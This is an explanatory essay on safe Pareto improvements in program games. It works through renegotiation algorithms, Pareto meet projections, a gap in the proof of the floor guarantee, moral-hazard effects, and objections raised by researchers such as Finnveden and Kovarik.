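In the numerical example, suppose the default programs fail to coordinate and player 2 has submitted the flexible program. Player 1's function finds that RN² accepts (2.4, 0.8) and leaves out the floor. The agreement set then contains only (2.4, 0.8), so both programs play it. If player 2 has submitted the rigid program instead, player 1's function includes the floor and both programs play (1, 1).

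Algorithm 1 is the special case where each function returns a single outcome and ignores the other player's function. Algorithm 2 also keeps the safety property of Proposition 1. Every outcome in the agreement set is at least as good for both players as the default, so if both players wrap their programs, neither does worse than with the default programs.

However, the algorithm does not ensure that the sets overlap. Two players who each insist on at least 2.5 can write that into Algorithm 2 and still end up with 0. The floor guarantee depends on what each player adds to their set. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof, each player adds their Pareto meet projection, a set of improvements that raise the other player's payoff no higher than the floor.

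### What the selection function has to do

The selection function matters most when the agreement set contains several efficient outcomes. If both players set caps of 2.5, the set contains every efficient lottery from (1.5, 2.5) to (2.5, 1.5). A rule that favours player 1 picks (2.5, 1.5), one that favours player 2 picks (1.5, 2.5), and one that maximises the smaller payoff picks (2, 2), though this last rule requires comparing payoffs that have no common unit.

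DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee also requires the rule to be transitive. Suppose the rule picks an outcome x, and the players then add outcomes to the agreement set that are all at least as good as x for everyone. The new pick must also be at least as good as x for everyone.

For example, let the agreement set be (2.4, 0.8) and (1, 1), and let the rule pick (1, 1). If the players add (1.2, 1), a transitive rule must pick (1.2, 1). A rule that switched to (2.4, 0.8) would still pick an efficient outcome from the set, but player 2 would lose 0.2 because the players had added an option no worse for either of them than (1, 1). Macé and colleagues point out that without transitivity, a player could have a reason not to add outcomes. Transitivity does not require fairness, since a rule that always picks player 1's favourite and breaks ties in player 2's favour is transitive.

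### Whether the players must bargain over the rule

Both programs must use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players would not fight over this rule as they fought over the slots, even though a rule that favours player 1 looks like another version of slot 1. In their view, choosing a rule is a pure coordination problem, like agreeing on a programming language. The players need to make the same choice, but neither cares which choice it is.

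The argument starts from the fact that the players can reproduce the result of any rule under any other rule. If two renegotiation functions lead to outcome x under one rule, the players can replace them with functions that accept only x. The agreement set then contains only x, so every rule picks x.

In the example with two caps of 2.5, the rule that favours player 1 gives player 2 only 1.5. But player 2 can lower the cap on player 1's payoff to 1.5. If player 1 does not respond, the best outcome left in the agreement set is (1.5, 2.5), which the rule favouring player 2 would have picked.

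To show how the players could settle on a selection function, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe an extended game. Each player submits a list of renegotiating programs, one for every possible selection function, all with the same default program. At the same time, one player, chosen arbitrarily, names a selection function. The other players then say in turn which function they choose. If all the players choose the same one, the corresponding programs run; otherwise, the default programs run. A player who expects equally good results from every selection function has no reason to reject the one already named.

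This last step depends on an assumption about players' beliefs. Formally, Macé and colleagues assume that, for any two selection functions and any outcome, a player thinks the others are equally likely under either function to choose renegotiation functions leading to that outcome. Informally, no player expects the choice of selection function to make the others bargain more or less aggressively. Macé and colleagues find this reasonable because a player disadvantaged by the selection function can compensate by accepting less.

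Although players can compensate, they may not expect each other to do so in exactly this way. Suppose player 2 believes that player 1 will set a generous cap of 2.5 under a rule that favours player 1, because that rule protects player 1, but a cap of only 1.5 under a rule that favours player 2. Player 2 can then get 2.5 under the first rule, by setting a cap of 1.5, but no more than 1.5 under the second, and so wants the rule that favours player 1. If player 1 holds the mirror-image beliefs, player 1 wants the rule that favours player 2, and they are bargaining over the rule after all.

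Compensation can also fail if both players attempt it. Suppose player 1 accepts only (2.5, 1.5), the result of one rule, and player 2 accepts only (1.5, 2.5), the result of another. The agreement set is then empty, whatever rule they have agreed on. Macé and colleagues accept that the conflict can move in this way. They say that any bargaining over selection functions can be translated into bargaining over renegotiation functions, which their construction is meant to handle.

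The argument convincingly shows only that no selection function excludes an outcome that another would allow, so a player has no reason to reject a rule merely because it appears to favour the other side. The claim that players will be indifferent between rules is a further assumption about their beliefs. Even indifferent players need a way to settle on one rule, such as the announcements in the extended game or a published standard. Two players who simultaneously submit Algorithm 2 with different selection functions have no shared rule for line 5, even if their renegotiation sets are identical.

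## Checking that each player would choose such a program

An SPI leaves every player at least as well off if all of them adopt it. However, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that this does not guarantee that each player will prefer beforehand to take part.

We hold one player's beliefs fixed and compare the program that player would otherwise submit with a version of it that renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues state assumptions under which the renegotiating version does at least as well against every program the player considers possible. Its expected payoff is then at least as high, whatever probabilities the player assigns to those programs.

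### When a wrapper costs nothing

Suppose player 1 plans to submit "always slot 1" in the Scheduling Game. Player 1 is considering wrapping it in Algorithm 1, the simple design with one proposal per program, and proposing slot 3 after any missed meeting. Player 1 thinks player 2 will submit one of three programs.

| Player 2's program | Player 1's payoff without a wrapper | Player 1's payoff with a wrapper |
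|---|---|---|
| Conditional program, no wrapper | 3 | 3 if it treats the wrapped program like "always slot 1", otherwise 0 |
| "Always slot 2", wrapped, proposes slot 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Always slot 2", wrapped, proposes a coin toss | 0 | 0 |

If the conditional program gives way to both versions of player 1's program, the wrapper can only help player 1. If it gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1", the wrapper lowers player 1's payoff by 3 in the first row and raises it by 1 in the second. Player 1 should then use the wrapper only if the second program is more than three times as likely as the first.

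DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out this loss with their Assumption 4, the first of their non-punishment assumptions. It applies when two programs do not renegotiate with each other, either because only one of them can or because their proposals differ. Write p₁ᵈ for the default program inside player 1's wrapped program p₁, and p₂ᵈ for the one inside player 2's. For every program p₂ that player 1 considers possible, two conditions must hold:

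1. p₂(p₁) = p₂(p₁ᵈ). Player 2's program responds to the wrapped program as it would to the default program inside.
2. p₁ᵈ(p₂) = p₁ᵈ(p₂ᵈ), if p₂ is wrapped and p₁ᵈ is a program player 1 would use in a subjective equilibrium. Player 1's default program likewise ignores player 2's wrapper.

The justification is that a wrapped program that fails to renegotiate acts as its default program would, so an opponent has no evident reason to treat the two differently. But the conditional program, as originally written, violates the first condition. Player 2 could easily rewrite it to look inside the wrapper, but Assumption 4 requires player 1 to be certain that player 2 has done so.

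Proposition 2 starts from any subjective equilibrium in which at least one program does not renegotiate. If the players' beliefs satisfy Assumption 4, we can wrap every such program with any renegotiation function, leave the beliefs unchanged, and still have a subjective equilibrium. The proof compares player 1's original program with the wrapped version against each of player 2's possible programs in turn.

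- **Player 2's program does not renegotiate.** The wrapped program runs its default program, so player 1's action stays the same. By the first condition, player 2's action does too.
- **Both programs renegotiate, but their proposals differ.** Both play their part of the default outcome. Without player 1's wrapper, player 2's program would have run its default program, and by the second condition player 1's program would have responded as it does to that default program. The outcome is the same.
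- **Both programs renegotiate and their proposals match.** The players move from the default outcome to one that is at least as good for both.

The wrapped program never does worse than the original, which was already a best choice given player 1's beliefs, so the wrapped program is a best choice too. The same argument applies to player 2.

The proposition does not guarantee the players a minimum payoff, because it holds for every renegotiation function, including functions that never agree, as in the third row of the table. To guarantee a minimum, the players need the renegotiation sets of Algorithm 2 and a rule for what to add to them.

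### The outcomes a player adds

Macé and colleagues explain the idea with Costly War. Aliceland and Bobbesia first agree on an outcome that will replace war if their bargaining fails, and then bargain exactly as they would have otherwise. The replacement makes no difference if they reach a deal, and leaves both better off than war if they don't. Neither country therefore risks anything by agreeing to the replacement, provided that it leaves the bargaining unchanged.

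In a program game, each player must choose the replacement alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues have each player add a particular set of improvements, the Pareto meet projection, or PMP. With m₁ and m₂ as the two players' floors, player 1's projection of an outcome x is

PMP₁(x) = all outcomes y with u₁(y) ≥ max(m₁, u₁(x)) and u₂(y) = max(m₂, u₂(x)).

Player 1's projection of an outcome x contains the outcomes where player 2 gets exactly the larger of their floor payoff and their payoff in x, and player 1 gets at least the larger of theirs. Player 2's projection swaps the players' roles. In the Scheduling Game, where the floor is (1, 1), each projection is a line of payoffs or a single point.

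| Outcome x | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| (2.4, 0.8) | (2.4, 1) to (3, 1) | (2.4, 1) to (2.4, 1.6) | (2.4, 1) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The two projections of the same outcome share exactly one payoff profile, which gives each player the larger of the floor and the payoff from x.

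The PMP-extension of a program is the same program with its player's projection added to its renegotiation set. If RN¹ is player 1's original renegotiation function and a is the default outcome, the extended function returns

RN¹(RN², a) ∪ PMP₁(x),

where x is the outcome that player 1's original program would have reached against this opponent, including any renegotiation. If the original program would have found no agreement, x is simply the default outcome a.

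The rigid and flexible programs from the previous section show why x must depend on the opponent. Player 1's original program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.8. It would have ended at (0, 0) against the rigid program, which accepts only (1, 1), so the extension adds the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the players agree on (1, 1). The original would have reached (2.4, 0.8) against the flexible program, so the extension adds only the line from (2.4, 1) to (3, 1). The flexible program accepts nothing on that line, so player 1 still gets 2.4.

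Now take the two players who each insist on at least 2.5 and so both end up with 0. If both extend their programs, the sets become:

- Player 1 accepts every outcome with u₁ ≥ 2.5, and every outcome with u₂ = 1 and u₁ ≥ 1.
- Player 2 accepts every outcome with u₂ ≥ 2.5, and every outcome with u₁ = 1 and u₂ ≥ 1.

The only payoff profile in both sets is (1, 1), so the selection function must select it, and each player gets 1. Each player only had to compute the floor and add a projection, without guessing which improvement the other would propose.

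### The conditions of Theorem 3

The main result, Theorem 3, applies the test of Proposition 2 to these extensions. DiGiovanni and colleagues state it for any program game with known payoffs in which the players may choose programs in the form of Algorithm 2. It has four further conditions:

1. **Continuous action sets.** Every player must have a non-empty projection of every outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues derive this from the continuity of the action sets, although with three or more players it needs a separate check.
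2. **A transitive selection function.** Adding outcomes that are no worse for anyone than the current pick must not lead to a pick that is worse for someone.
3. **Assumption 8(i).** A program that does not have the form of Algorithm 2 responds to one that does as it would to the default program inside. This must hold for every program that a player uses in a subjective equilibrium or that another player considers possible.
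4. **Assumption 8(ii).** Each player is certain that extending their own program will not be punished. For every program of player 2 that player 1 considers possible, player 2's renegotiation set against the extended program must equal its set against the original, plus at most some outcomes from player 1's projection.

If R̃N¹ is the extended version of RN¹, Assumption 8(ii) is that RN²(R̃N¹, a) = RN²(RN¹, a) ∪ V for some possibly empty V ⊆ PMP₁(x). Player 2's program must still accept everything it would have accepted from the original program. It may add only outcomes in player 1's projection, even if player 1 would welcome others. DiGiovanni and colleagues state the assumption for every program player 1 might extend, but note that it only has to hold for programs that player 1 would use in a subjective equilibrium.

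Assumption 8(ii) is the disputed part of the theorem, because a player who can count on a fallback has less to lose by demanding more. The argument for it is that the projection contains no outcome better for player 2 than x and worse for player 1, so player 2 gains nothing by changing the set in a way that hurts player 1.

Under these conditions, the theorem applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than the floor. If every player switches to the PMP-extension of their program, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player gets at least the floor.

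### The proof

We first rewrite every program in the form of Algorithm 2. A program that does not renegotiate becomes the default program of a new one whose renegotiation set is always empty. Against another program of the same form, the empty set rules out any agreement, so the new program responds to the opponent's default program. By Assumption 8(i), the original would have done the same. Against any other program, the new one runs the original, and Assumption 8(i) ensures that the opponent doesn't react to the change. We can therefore treat every program as a renegotiating one.

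The second step compares player 1's program with its extension against a single program of player 2. The default outcome is the same in both cases. By Assumption 8(ii), the agreement set keeps all its old members, and anything new comes from player 1's projection. Three things can happen:

- **The agreement set gains nothing.** The outcome stays the same.
- **It was empty and now contains part of the projection.** The players move from the default outcome to one that is at least as good for both.
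- **It already contained an agreement and now contains part of the projection too.** Every new member is at least as good for both players as the old pick, so a transitive selection function must choose an outcome that is also at least as good for both.

So the extension does at least as well as the original against every program that player 1 considers possible, and its expected payoff is at least as high. Since the original was a best choice, the extension is too. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the extended programs form a subjective equilibrium.

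The third step is a proof by contradiction, which assumes that both players have extended their programs and one of them still gets less than the floor. Both players' sets contain the outcome where the two projections meet, so there is an agreement. Every outcome in a projection gives both players at least the floor, so the selection function must have picked an outcome from the original agreement set. Transitivity requires this outcome to be at least as good for both players as the original pick, which was efficient within that set. The two must therefore have the same payoffs. But the outcome where the projections meet is better for the player below the floor and no worse for the other, and a selection function may not pick an outcome when such an improvement is available.

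### A gap in the third step

The third step works only if both players project the same outcome. They do when both insist on 2.5, because each projects (0, 0), but the published definition does not ensure this in general. When two extended programs play each other, player 1's program adds the projection of the outcome that player 1's original program would have reached against player 2's extended program. Player 2's program adds the projection of the outcome that player 2's original program would have reached against player 1's extended program, and the two projections can differ.

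For example, suppose player 1 is sure that player 2 accepts only slot 2, and so submits a program that demands slot 1 but accepts only (1, 3) in renegotiation. Player 2 makes the mirror-image mistake and accepts only (3, 1). The original programs end at (0, 0) because each accepts only the other player's favourite. Player 2's extension offers player 1's original program everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so that pair of programs would have agreed on (1, 3). That outcome is efficient, so its projection is also (1, 3), and player 1's extension adds nothing to what player 1 already accepted. For the same reason, player 2's extension still accepts only (3, 1). Both players therefore still get 0 after extending their programs, although all the conditions of the theorem hold.

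In their proof, DiGiovanni and colleagues treat each set as if it contained the projection of the final outcome, which in this example would be the projection of (0, 0). One way to close this gap is to have each extended program project the outcome that the two original programs would have reached against each other. The sets in the example would then share (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the selection function would pick slot 1 or slot 2. But the second step would then need a new check against opponents who have also extended their programs.

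The third step also requires that the submitted programs actually respond to extensions as Assumption 8(ii) describes. The theorem requires only that the players believe the programs will do so, and in a subjective equilibrium those beliefs can be wrong.

### Keeping a default that is better than the floor

Some defaults pay a player more than the floor, and a guarantee of the floor alone would be worth less to that player than the default. Proposition 4 covers this case. It applies under the conditions of Theorem 3 when the players wrap their default programs in Algorithm 2 and each player's renegotiation set includes that player's projection. The wrapping is then an SPI, and each player i gets at least

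max(default payoff of player i, mᵢ).

In the Scheduling Game, default payoffs of (2.4, 0.8) become at least (2.4, 1), so player 2's payoff rises to the floor without lowering player 1's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player still gets at least the mutual defection payoff of 1.

### Why the selection function must be transitive

Suppose the players' original agreement set contains (0.8, 2) and (2, 0.8), and the selection function picks (0.8, 2). Player 1's payoff of 0.8 is below the floor of 1. The two projections of (0.8, 2) meet at (1, 2), so if both players extend their programs, (1, 2) is added to the agreement set.

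Because (0.8, 2) is now inefficient, a transitive function must choose (1, 2), the only other available outcome that is at least as good for both players. A function that is not transitive could switch to (2, 0.8), which is still efficient within the set because it gives player 1 more than any other member. The extension would then reduce player 2's payoff from 2 to 0.8, which is below the floor, so player 2 would have a reason not to extend.

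The condition is fairly easy to meet. A function is transitive if it gives every outcome a fixed score that rises with each player's payoff, picks the outcome with the highest score, and always breaks ties in the same order. A weighted sum of the payoffs is one such score. With a fixed score, adding (1, 2) cannot make the function pick (2, 0.8), because it already picked (0.8, 2) over (2, 0.8), and (1, 2) scores higher than both. The condition can fail when a function changes how it ranks the old outcomes after a new one is added.

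### Indifferent players

Theorem 3 shows that each player does at least as well by extending, but not necessarily better. The original programs remain a subjective equilibrium, so a player who keeps the original is not making a mistake given their beliefs. For example, if player 1 insists on 2.5 and is certain that player 2 will never accept a payoff as low as 1, player 1 expects the same payoff with or without the extension.

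DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players who are indifferent choose the larger renegotiation set. They reason that, other things being equal, people prefer more opportunities to coordinate. Macé and colleagues include this tie-breaking rule in their statement of the guarantee. Under this rule, every player receives at least the floor with certainty, not just on average.

Tie-breaking matters less if player 1 thinks there is some chance q that player 2 will accept (1, 1) after what would otherwise be a missed meeting. The extension then raises player 1's expected payoff by q. But if the effort of writing and checking the extra code lowers player 1's payoff by 0.01, player 1 will add the extension only if q is above 1%.

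The guarantee also requires every player to extend. If player 1 adds the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2 still insists on 2.5, the sets do not overlap and both get 0, which is what player 1 would have got without extending.

The same incentive argument also supports a smaller addition that does not secure the floor. Player 1 could add only (3, 1), their best point in the projection of (0, 0), and player 2 could add only (1, 3). Neither would expect to lose by this, but the sets would still not overlap. If each player instead added only the worst point in their own projection, both would add (1, 1) and reach the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues include the whole projection because a player who accepts (1, 1) would presumably also accept outcomes that are better for themselves and no better for the opponent.

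The paper offers two replies to the problem of players who add only their favourite point. First, the tie-breaking rule favours the whole projection because it is the larger set. Second, a player can build the full extension into the default program and put the self-favouring version around it. If the outer programs fail to agree, the inner ones can still bring both players up to the payoff floor.

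The tie-breaking rule does not lead players to accept every possible improvement. If player 1 added outcomes beyond the projection, those outcomes would be better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than player 1's favourite, so player 2 would have a reason to reject that favourite.

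## Checking whether the floor makes players demand more

Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 both compare a program with a renegotiating version of it that makes the same initial demands, so neither covers a player who expects the floor and therefore chooses a program that demands more. DiGiovanni likens this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss.

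The following example takes its payoffs from the Scheduling Game but is otherwise not from the literature. Each player chooses between two programs, Hard and Soft. Hard always demands its player's favourite slot. Soft accepts that demand when it faces Hard, and if both players choose Soft, a coin toss decides the slot.

| | Player 2 chooses Soft | Player 2 chooses Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Soft** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
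| **Player 1 chooses Hard** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 without the floor; 1, 1 with it |

Without the floor, the game has one equilibrium in which both players choose Hard with the same probability h. Against this opponent, Soft earns 2(1 − h) + h = 2 − h on average, and Hard earns 3(1 − h) = 3 − 3h. These payoffs are equal when h is one half, and each player expects 1.5.

Now suppose both programs fall back on (1, 1) after a clash. Hard earns 3 − 2h, which is more than Soft's 2 − h unless the opponent is certain to choose Hard, in which case Hard and Soft each earn 1. Hard is now weakly dominant: it is never worse than Soft and sometimes better. If both players choose it, each gets 1, although each expected 1.5 before the floor existed. If both had kept choosing Hard half the time, each would have expected 1.75.

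The floor hurts the players only if it makes them choose Hard often enough to outweigh its benefit. If both choose Hard with probability h, each expects 2 − 2h² without the floor and 2 − h² with it. If h is one half without the floor, they gain from the floor as long as h stays below about 71%. If they already chose Hard more often than that, the floor can't lower their average payoff, because they expected less than 1 without it and expect at least 1 with it. Two players who were certain to choose Hard gain 1 each.

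A less generous fallback does not avoid the problem. Here is the symmetric equilibrium for four possible payoffs after a clash:

| Payoff to each player after a clash | Probability of Hard | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Every improvement in the fallback, up to the floor, makes the players worse off in equilibrium. Without the floor, a player who is unsure what the opponent will do has a reason to choose Soft, because Hard risks a payoff of 0. The floor removes that risk. The usual intuition for the floor, as DiGiovanni roughly puts it, is that a fallback gives the other side no perverse incentive if it is no better for them than conceding everything. This is true of a player who is certain to face Hard, since Soft and Hard then give the same payoff, but not of a player who is unsure.

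The example assumes that players work out the new equilibrium and move to it. Real bargainers might not, and it is still an equilibrium for one player to choose Hard while the other chooses Soft. So the example shows that a floor can lower payoffs, but not how often it would.

### Why the theorem still holds

All of this is consistent with Theorem 3, which starts from a subjective equilibrium of a game where renegotiating programs are already available. The theorem doesn't compare that game to one without renegotiation. If the prospect of renegotiation makes Hard the better choice, the players' original programs are already Hard. The theorem then compares Hard without the extension, which yields 0 in a clash, to Hard with the extension, which yields 1.

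The theorem also keeps each player's beliefs fixed. In the example, each player goes from believing that the opponent chooses Hard half the time to believing that the opponent always does. Under either belief, adding the floor is at least as good as leaving it out. The floor makes no cell of the payoff table worse for anyone, but the players lose on average because they move to a different cell.

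A player can't escape this loss by being the only one to refuse the floor. If the opponent chooses Hard, a player who refuses the floor gets 0 from Hard and 1 from Soft, so refusing gains nothing. To escape the loss, both players would have to refuse the floor, and each would have to believe that the other had too.

### Finnveden's objection

So far, the extension has been harmless against any fixed opponent. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the work, questioned whether players have good reason to believe even that. According to DiGiovanni, he objected that an extended program offers its fallback to any program in the form of Algorithm 2, however aggressively that program renegotiates, so the other player has little to lose by accepting less.

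We can put numbers on this too. Suppose the default programs clash, and player 2 is choosing between two renegotiating programs. The moderate one accepts any outcome that pays player 2 at least 2. The strict one accepts only slot 2 and the floor, (1, 1). Player 2 thinks that player 1's program will give way with probability g, accepting anything that pays player 1 at least 1, and will otherwise hold out for at least 2. The selection function picks the most equal of the efficient outcomes in the agreement set. Player 2's payoffs are then:

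| Player 2's program | Player 1 gives way | Player 1 holds out, no extension | Player 1 holds out, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 has not extended the program, the strict program earns 3g on average and is better than the moderate one only if g is above two thirds. If player 1 has extended it, the strict program earns 3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g and is better if g is above one half. At g = 0.6, player 2 would therefore choose the moderate program against unextended programs, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and the strict program against extended ones, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1.

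Macé and colleagues argue that the other player has no reason to punish an extension, taking that player's renegotiation set as given. Finnveden's objection is about which set that player chooses in the first place. Macé and colleagues also call a hostile response pointless, but player 2 in the table can gain by being strict.

This weakens the case for Assumption 8(ii), under which a player is certain that no opponent will narrow its set because of the extension. DiGiovanni now defends the non-punishment assumptions for the case where player A offers the fallback only if player B does not bargain harder against those who renegotiate. B then has no reason to bargain harder, because doing so would forfeit the fallback. The published programs do not impose this condition. Theorem 3 still follows from its assumptions, but players have less reason to hold the beliefs it requires.

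### The proposed repair

DiGiovanni accepts the objection and proposes to make the offer conditional, so that a player adds the Pareto meet projection only if the other program does not respond by tightening its own set. In outline, player 1's program could do this in three steps:

1. Work out which outcomes player 2's program would accept from player 1's original program.
2. Work out which outcomes it would accept from the extended program.
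3. Add the projection only if nothing from the first list is missing from the second.

An opponent who demands more in response to the extension then loses the fallback. But the offer now depends on player 2's response, which may depend on the offer. The programs must resolve this circularity without running each other forever, and the incentive proof has to be redone for the new class of programs.

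DiGiovanni expects the problem to be straightforward to avoid but has not confirmed that the repair works formally. The Center on Long-Term Risk posted the agenda on a forum in April 2026, and a copy from August still lists that confirmation as unfinished. In August, the center's website also still presented the 2025 conference version of the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues.

Even if the repair works, the three-step test catches only programs that retaliate against the extension, so it misses a player who wrote a stricter program because they expected the extension. Suppose player 2's strict program accepts only slot 2 and the floor, whether or not player 1 has extended. It passes the test because its two lists are identical. Player 1's program still offers the floor, and player 2 still gets 1 instead of 0 when player 1 holds out.

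### What a player would have demanded otherwise

To rule out that kind of anticipation, we need to compare a player's demands with what the player would have demanded in other circumstances. DiGiovanni proposes two such comparisons:

- **Participation independence:** the player makes the same demands as if the other player had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the player makes the same demands as if they had known, before setting them, that the other player would not take part.

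Let pᵢ be the program to which player i applies the SPI. Let pᵢᴾ be the program player i would have chosen if the others had in fact submitted their original programs, and let pᵢᶠ be the program player i would have chosen if player i had believed the others would submit them. Participation independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᴾ, and foreknowledge independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᶠ. Both also require that the SPI itself leave the program's demands unchanged. DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and says they may change.

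A player can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, a player demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if they had known in advance that the other side would opt out.

The Soft and Hard example has the same structure. The players submit their programs simultaneously, so player 1's choice of Hard cannot depend on whether player 2 renegotiates, and participation independence holds automatically. But if player 1 had known that player 2 would refuse to renegotiate, they would have been playing the game without the floor, where the symmetric equilibrium has each player choosing Hard only half the time. So participation independence does not rule out the fall from 1.5 to 1.

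DiGiovanni argues for participation independence on the grounds that a player who joins an SPI with someone who satisfies this condition bargains from no worse a position than a player who refuses. In the simultaneous setting, DiGiovanni holds that this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each player to prefer the SPI. Those conditions protect a player from losing by joining, but they do not ensure that the players end up better off than if nobody had heard of renegotiation.

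Foreknowledge independence would prevent that loss. Some researchers consider it important, but DiGiovanni finds the exact argument for requiring it less clear. One advantage is that it limits the damage if the other side opts out after all. Suppose the player in DiGiovanni's example meets an opponent who does not renegotiate and demands 45%. A demand for 50% would fit within the resource, but if the player raised it to 60% because they expected a fallback, they cause a conflict that the fallback isn't there to soften.

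### When one player moves first

Participation independence is not guaranteed when one player can see the other's program before choosing. Suppose player 1 commits to Hard and player 2 then replies. If player 1 refuses to renegotiate, player 2 gets 1 from Soft and 0 from Hard, so player 2 chooses Soft and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 is willing to renegotiate to the floor, player 2 gets 1 either way and no longer has a reason to prefer Soft. If player 2 then chooses Hard, player 1 gets 1 instead of 3.

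A first mover in this position would rather not offer the floor. Macé and colleagues describe a rule from their unpublished work that deals with this problem. Each player uses the default program they would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiates only with opponents whose default programs follow the same rule. Player 2 would have given way to a player 1 who refused to renegotiate, so under the rule player 2 also gives way here, and player 1 keeps the payoff of 3.

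Macé and colleagues report that players have an individual incentive to follow this rule, but only under stronger assumptions about beliefs than in the simultaneous case. DiGiovanni says the core argument seems to hold even when players don't commit simultaneously, but the details need checking. To follow the rule, player 1 must also work out what player 2 would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than reading what player 2's program does now.

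### Opponents who use only crude information

All the arguments against punishment assume that players set their demands using detailed knowledge of each other's programs. James Faville and Finnveden pointed out to DiGiovanni that players may prefer much cruder information, such as whether the other program renegotiates at all.

They could have a good reason for this. A program that responds to every detail of its opponent can be manipulated. In the Scheduling Game, for example, the conditional program gives way to anyone who submits "always slot 1". A player can avoid being exploited like this by ignoring the details, but then they can't distinguish a program that makes its usual demands and merely adds a fallback from one that will give way under pressure.

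Suppose player 2 does not renegotiate and takes any renegotiation step as a sign that the other player is anxious to avoid conflict. Player 2 might then insist on slot 2 against every program with such a step. Player 1's underlying demand is the same, but player 2 responds to it less favourably because of the wrapper. This violates Assumption 8(i), which says that programs that never renegotiate ignore the wrapper. The repair does not help, because a player who never renegotiates has no fallback to lose.

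DiGiovanni proposes researching how robust the results are when players rely on such crude indicators. No one has yet proved that the floor still holds in that case. How serious the problem is will depend on how many opponents opt out and what they infer from another player's willingness to renegotiate.

### What the improvement is measured against

Like the difficulties so far, two older objections to SPIs concern how players choose the programs that renegotiation then improves. Caspar Oesterheld calls one of them a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the new instructions are at least as good for everyone as the default ones, but a player might prefer some third set of instructions to both.

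The desert example contains such an alternative. The parliaments tell their commissions to treat an unarmed clash as if it paid −3, although it really pays each side 1. With no armies involved, demanding the desert gives Aliceland 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia refrains. The same holds for Bobbesia, so each parliament would do better to appoint a commission that always demands the desert. If both do, each country gets 1. Aliceland is then worse off than under the default if Bobbesia's commission would have given way, because the default would have paid Aliceland 2.

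Conditional programs can deter either parliament from departing from a shared set of instructions, but this does not explain why the parliaments would settle on those instructions rather than others they might prefer.

DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with an SPI that improves on any programs the players might choose, which DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to provide. No default is then privileged. If a parliament prefers a commission that always demands the desert, renegotiation starts from that commission and improves on whatever it would have done. This explains well why a player would add renegotiation to their preferred program. It does not settle which program the player will prefer once renegotiation is available, and the loss in the Soft and Hard example arises from that choice.

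Vojtech Kovarik objects that the standard presentation of SPIs is unrealistic because the players seem to discover a way to soften conflict only after settling how they would bargain. In practice, they may know about that option much earlier and choose their representatives accordingly. For example, a parliament that expects unarmed clashes could appoint a more hawkish commission than it would if it expected war.

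Oesterheld has replied that a player might use their usual representative, as a client might hire their usual lawyer, and that it is hard in practice to judge how hawkish different lawyers are. If so, demands may change little, and the players' expected payoffs in the earlier example would stay close to 1.75, their value with unchanged demands. This reply is weaker when players can shape their representatives directly. Oesterheld himself sees a problem if someone who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years expects threats to be less dangerous and so makes many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train AI systems.

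That remark concerns surrogate goals, a related kind of SPI. An agent designs its successor to care about something new and otherwise unimportant, in the hope that others will threaten this instead of what the agent really values. As a remedy, Oesterheld suggests adopting the surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni explains why the order could matter. If the goal comes first, the agent that sets the demands cares about the new target and has a reason not to provoke threats against it, whereas an agent that sets the demands before the goal is adopted has nothing at stake in those threats.

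Foreknowledge independence turns Kovarik's concern into a condition we can check. A player meets it if they would have chosen the same representative and the same demands had they known the other side would opt out. But the condition does not give players an incentive to meet it. A player who would profit from raising their demand needs some other reason not to, such as an opponent who can detect the increase and will then refuse to renegotiate.

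### Renegotiation in repeated games

Economists have studied a similar problem in repeated games, where the threat of future punishment can keep players cooperating. Suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and in each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4. Each player can threaten to defect forever once the other defects. A defector then gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so a player who values each round at least half as much as the one before gains nothing overall by defecting.

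However, carrying out the threat hurts both players. After a defection, they could agree to ignore it and return to cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 2. If they expect to do this, a defector gains 1 and loses nothing, so the threat no longer sustains cooperation. Similarly, in the Soft and Hard example, the risk of getting 0 in a clash keeps the players from always choosing Hard, but it no longer does so once they expect to renegotiate.

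Research that began with Bernheim and Ray, Farrell and Maskin, and Pearce therefore looks for renegotiation-proof equilibria. Whatever has happened so far, the players would never jointly want to switch from such an equilibrium to another available one. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, argue that this approach leaves out what happens when players fail to agree. In their model, two players negotiate at the start of each round and can pay each other money. If they disagree, they may play badly until they next negotiate. If they agree, they maximise their joint payoff and divide the gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power.

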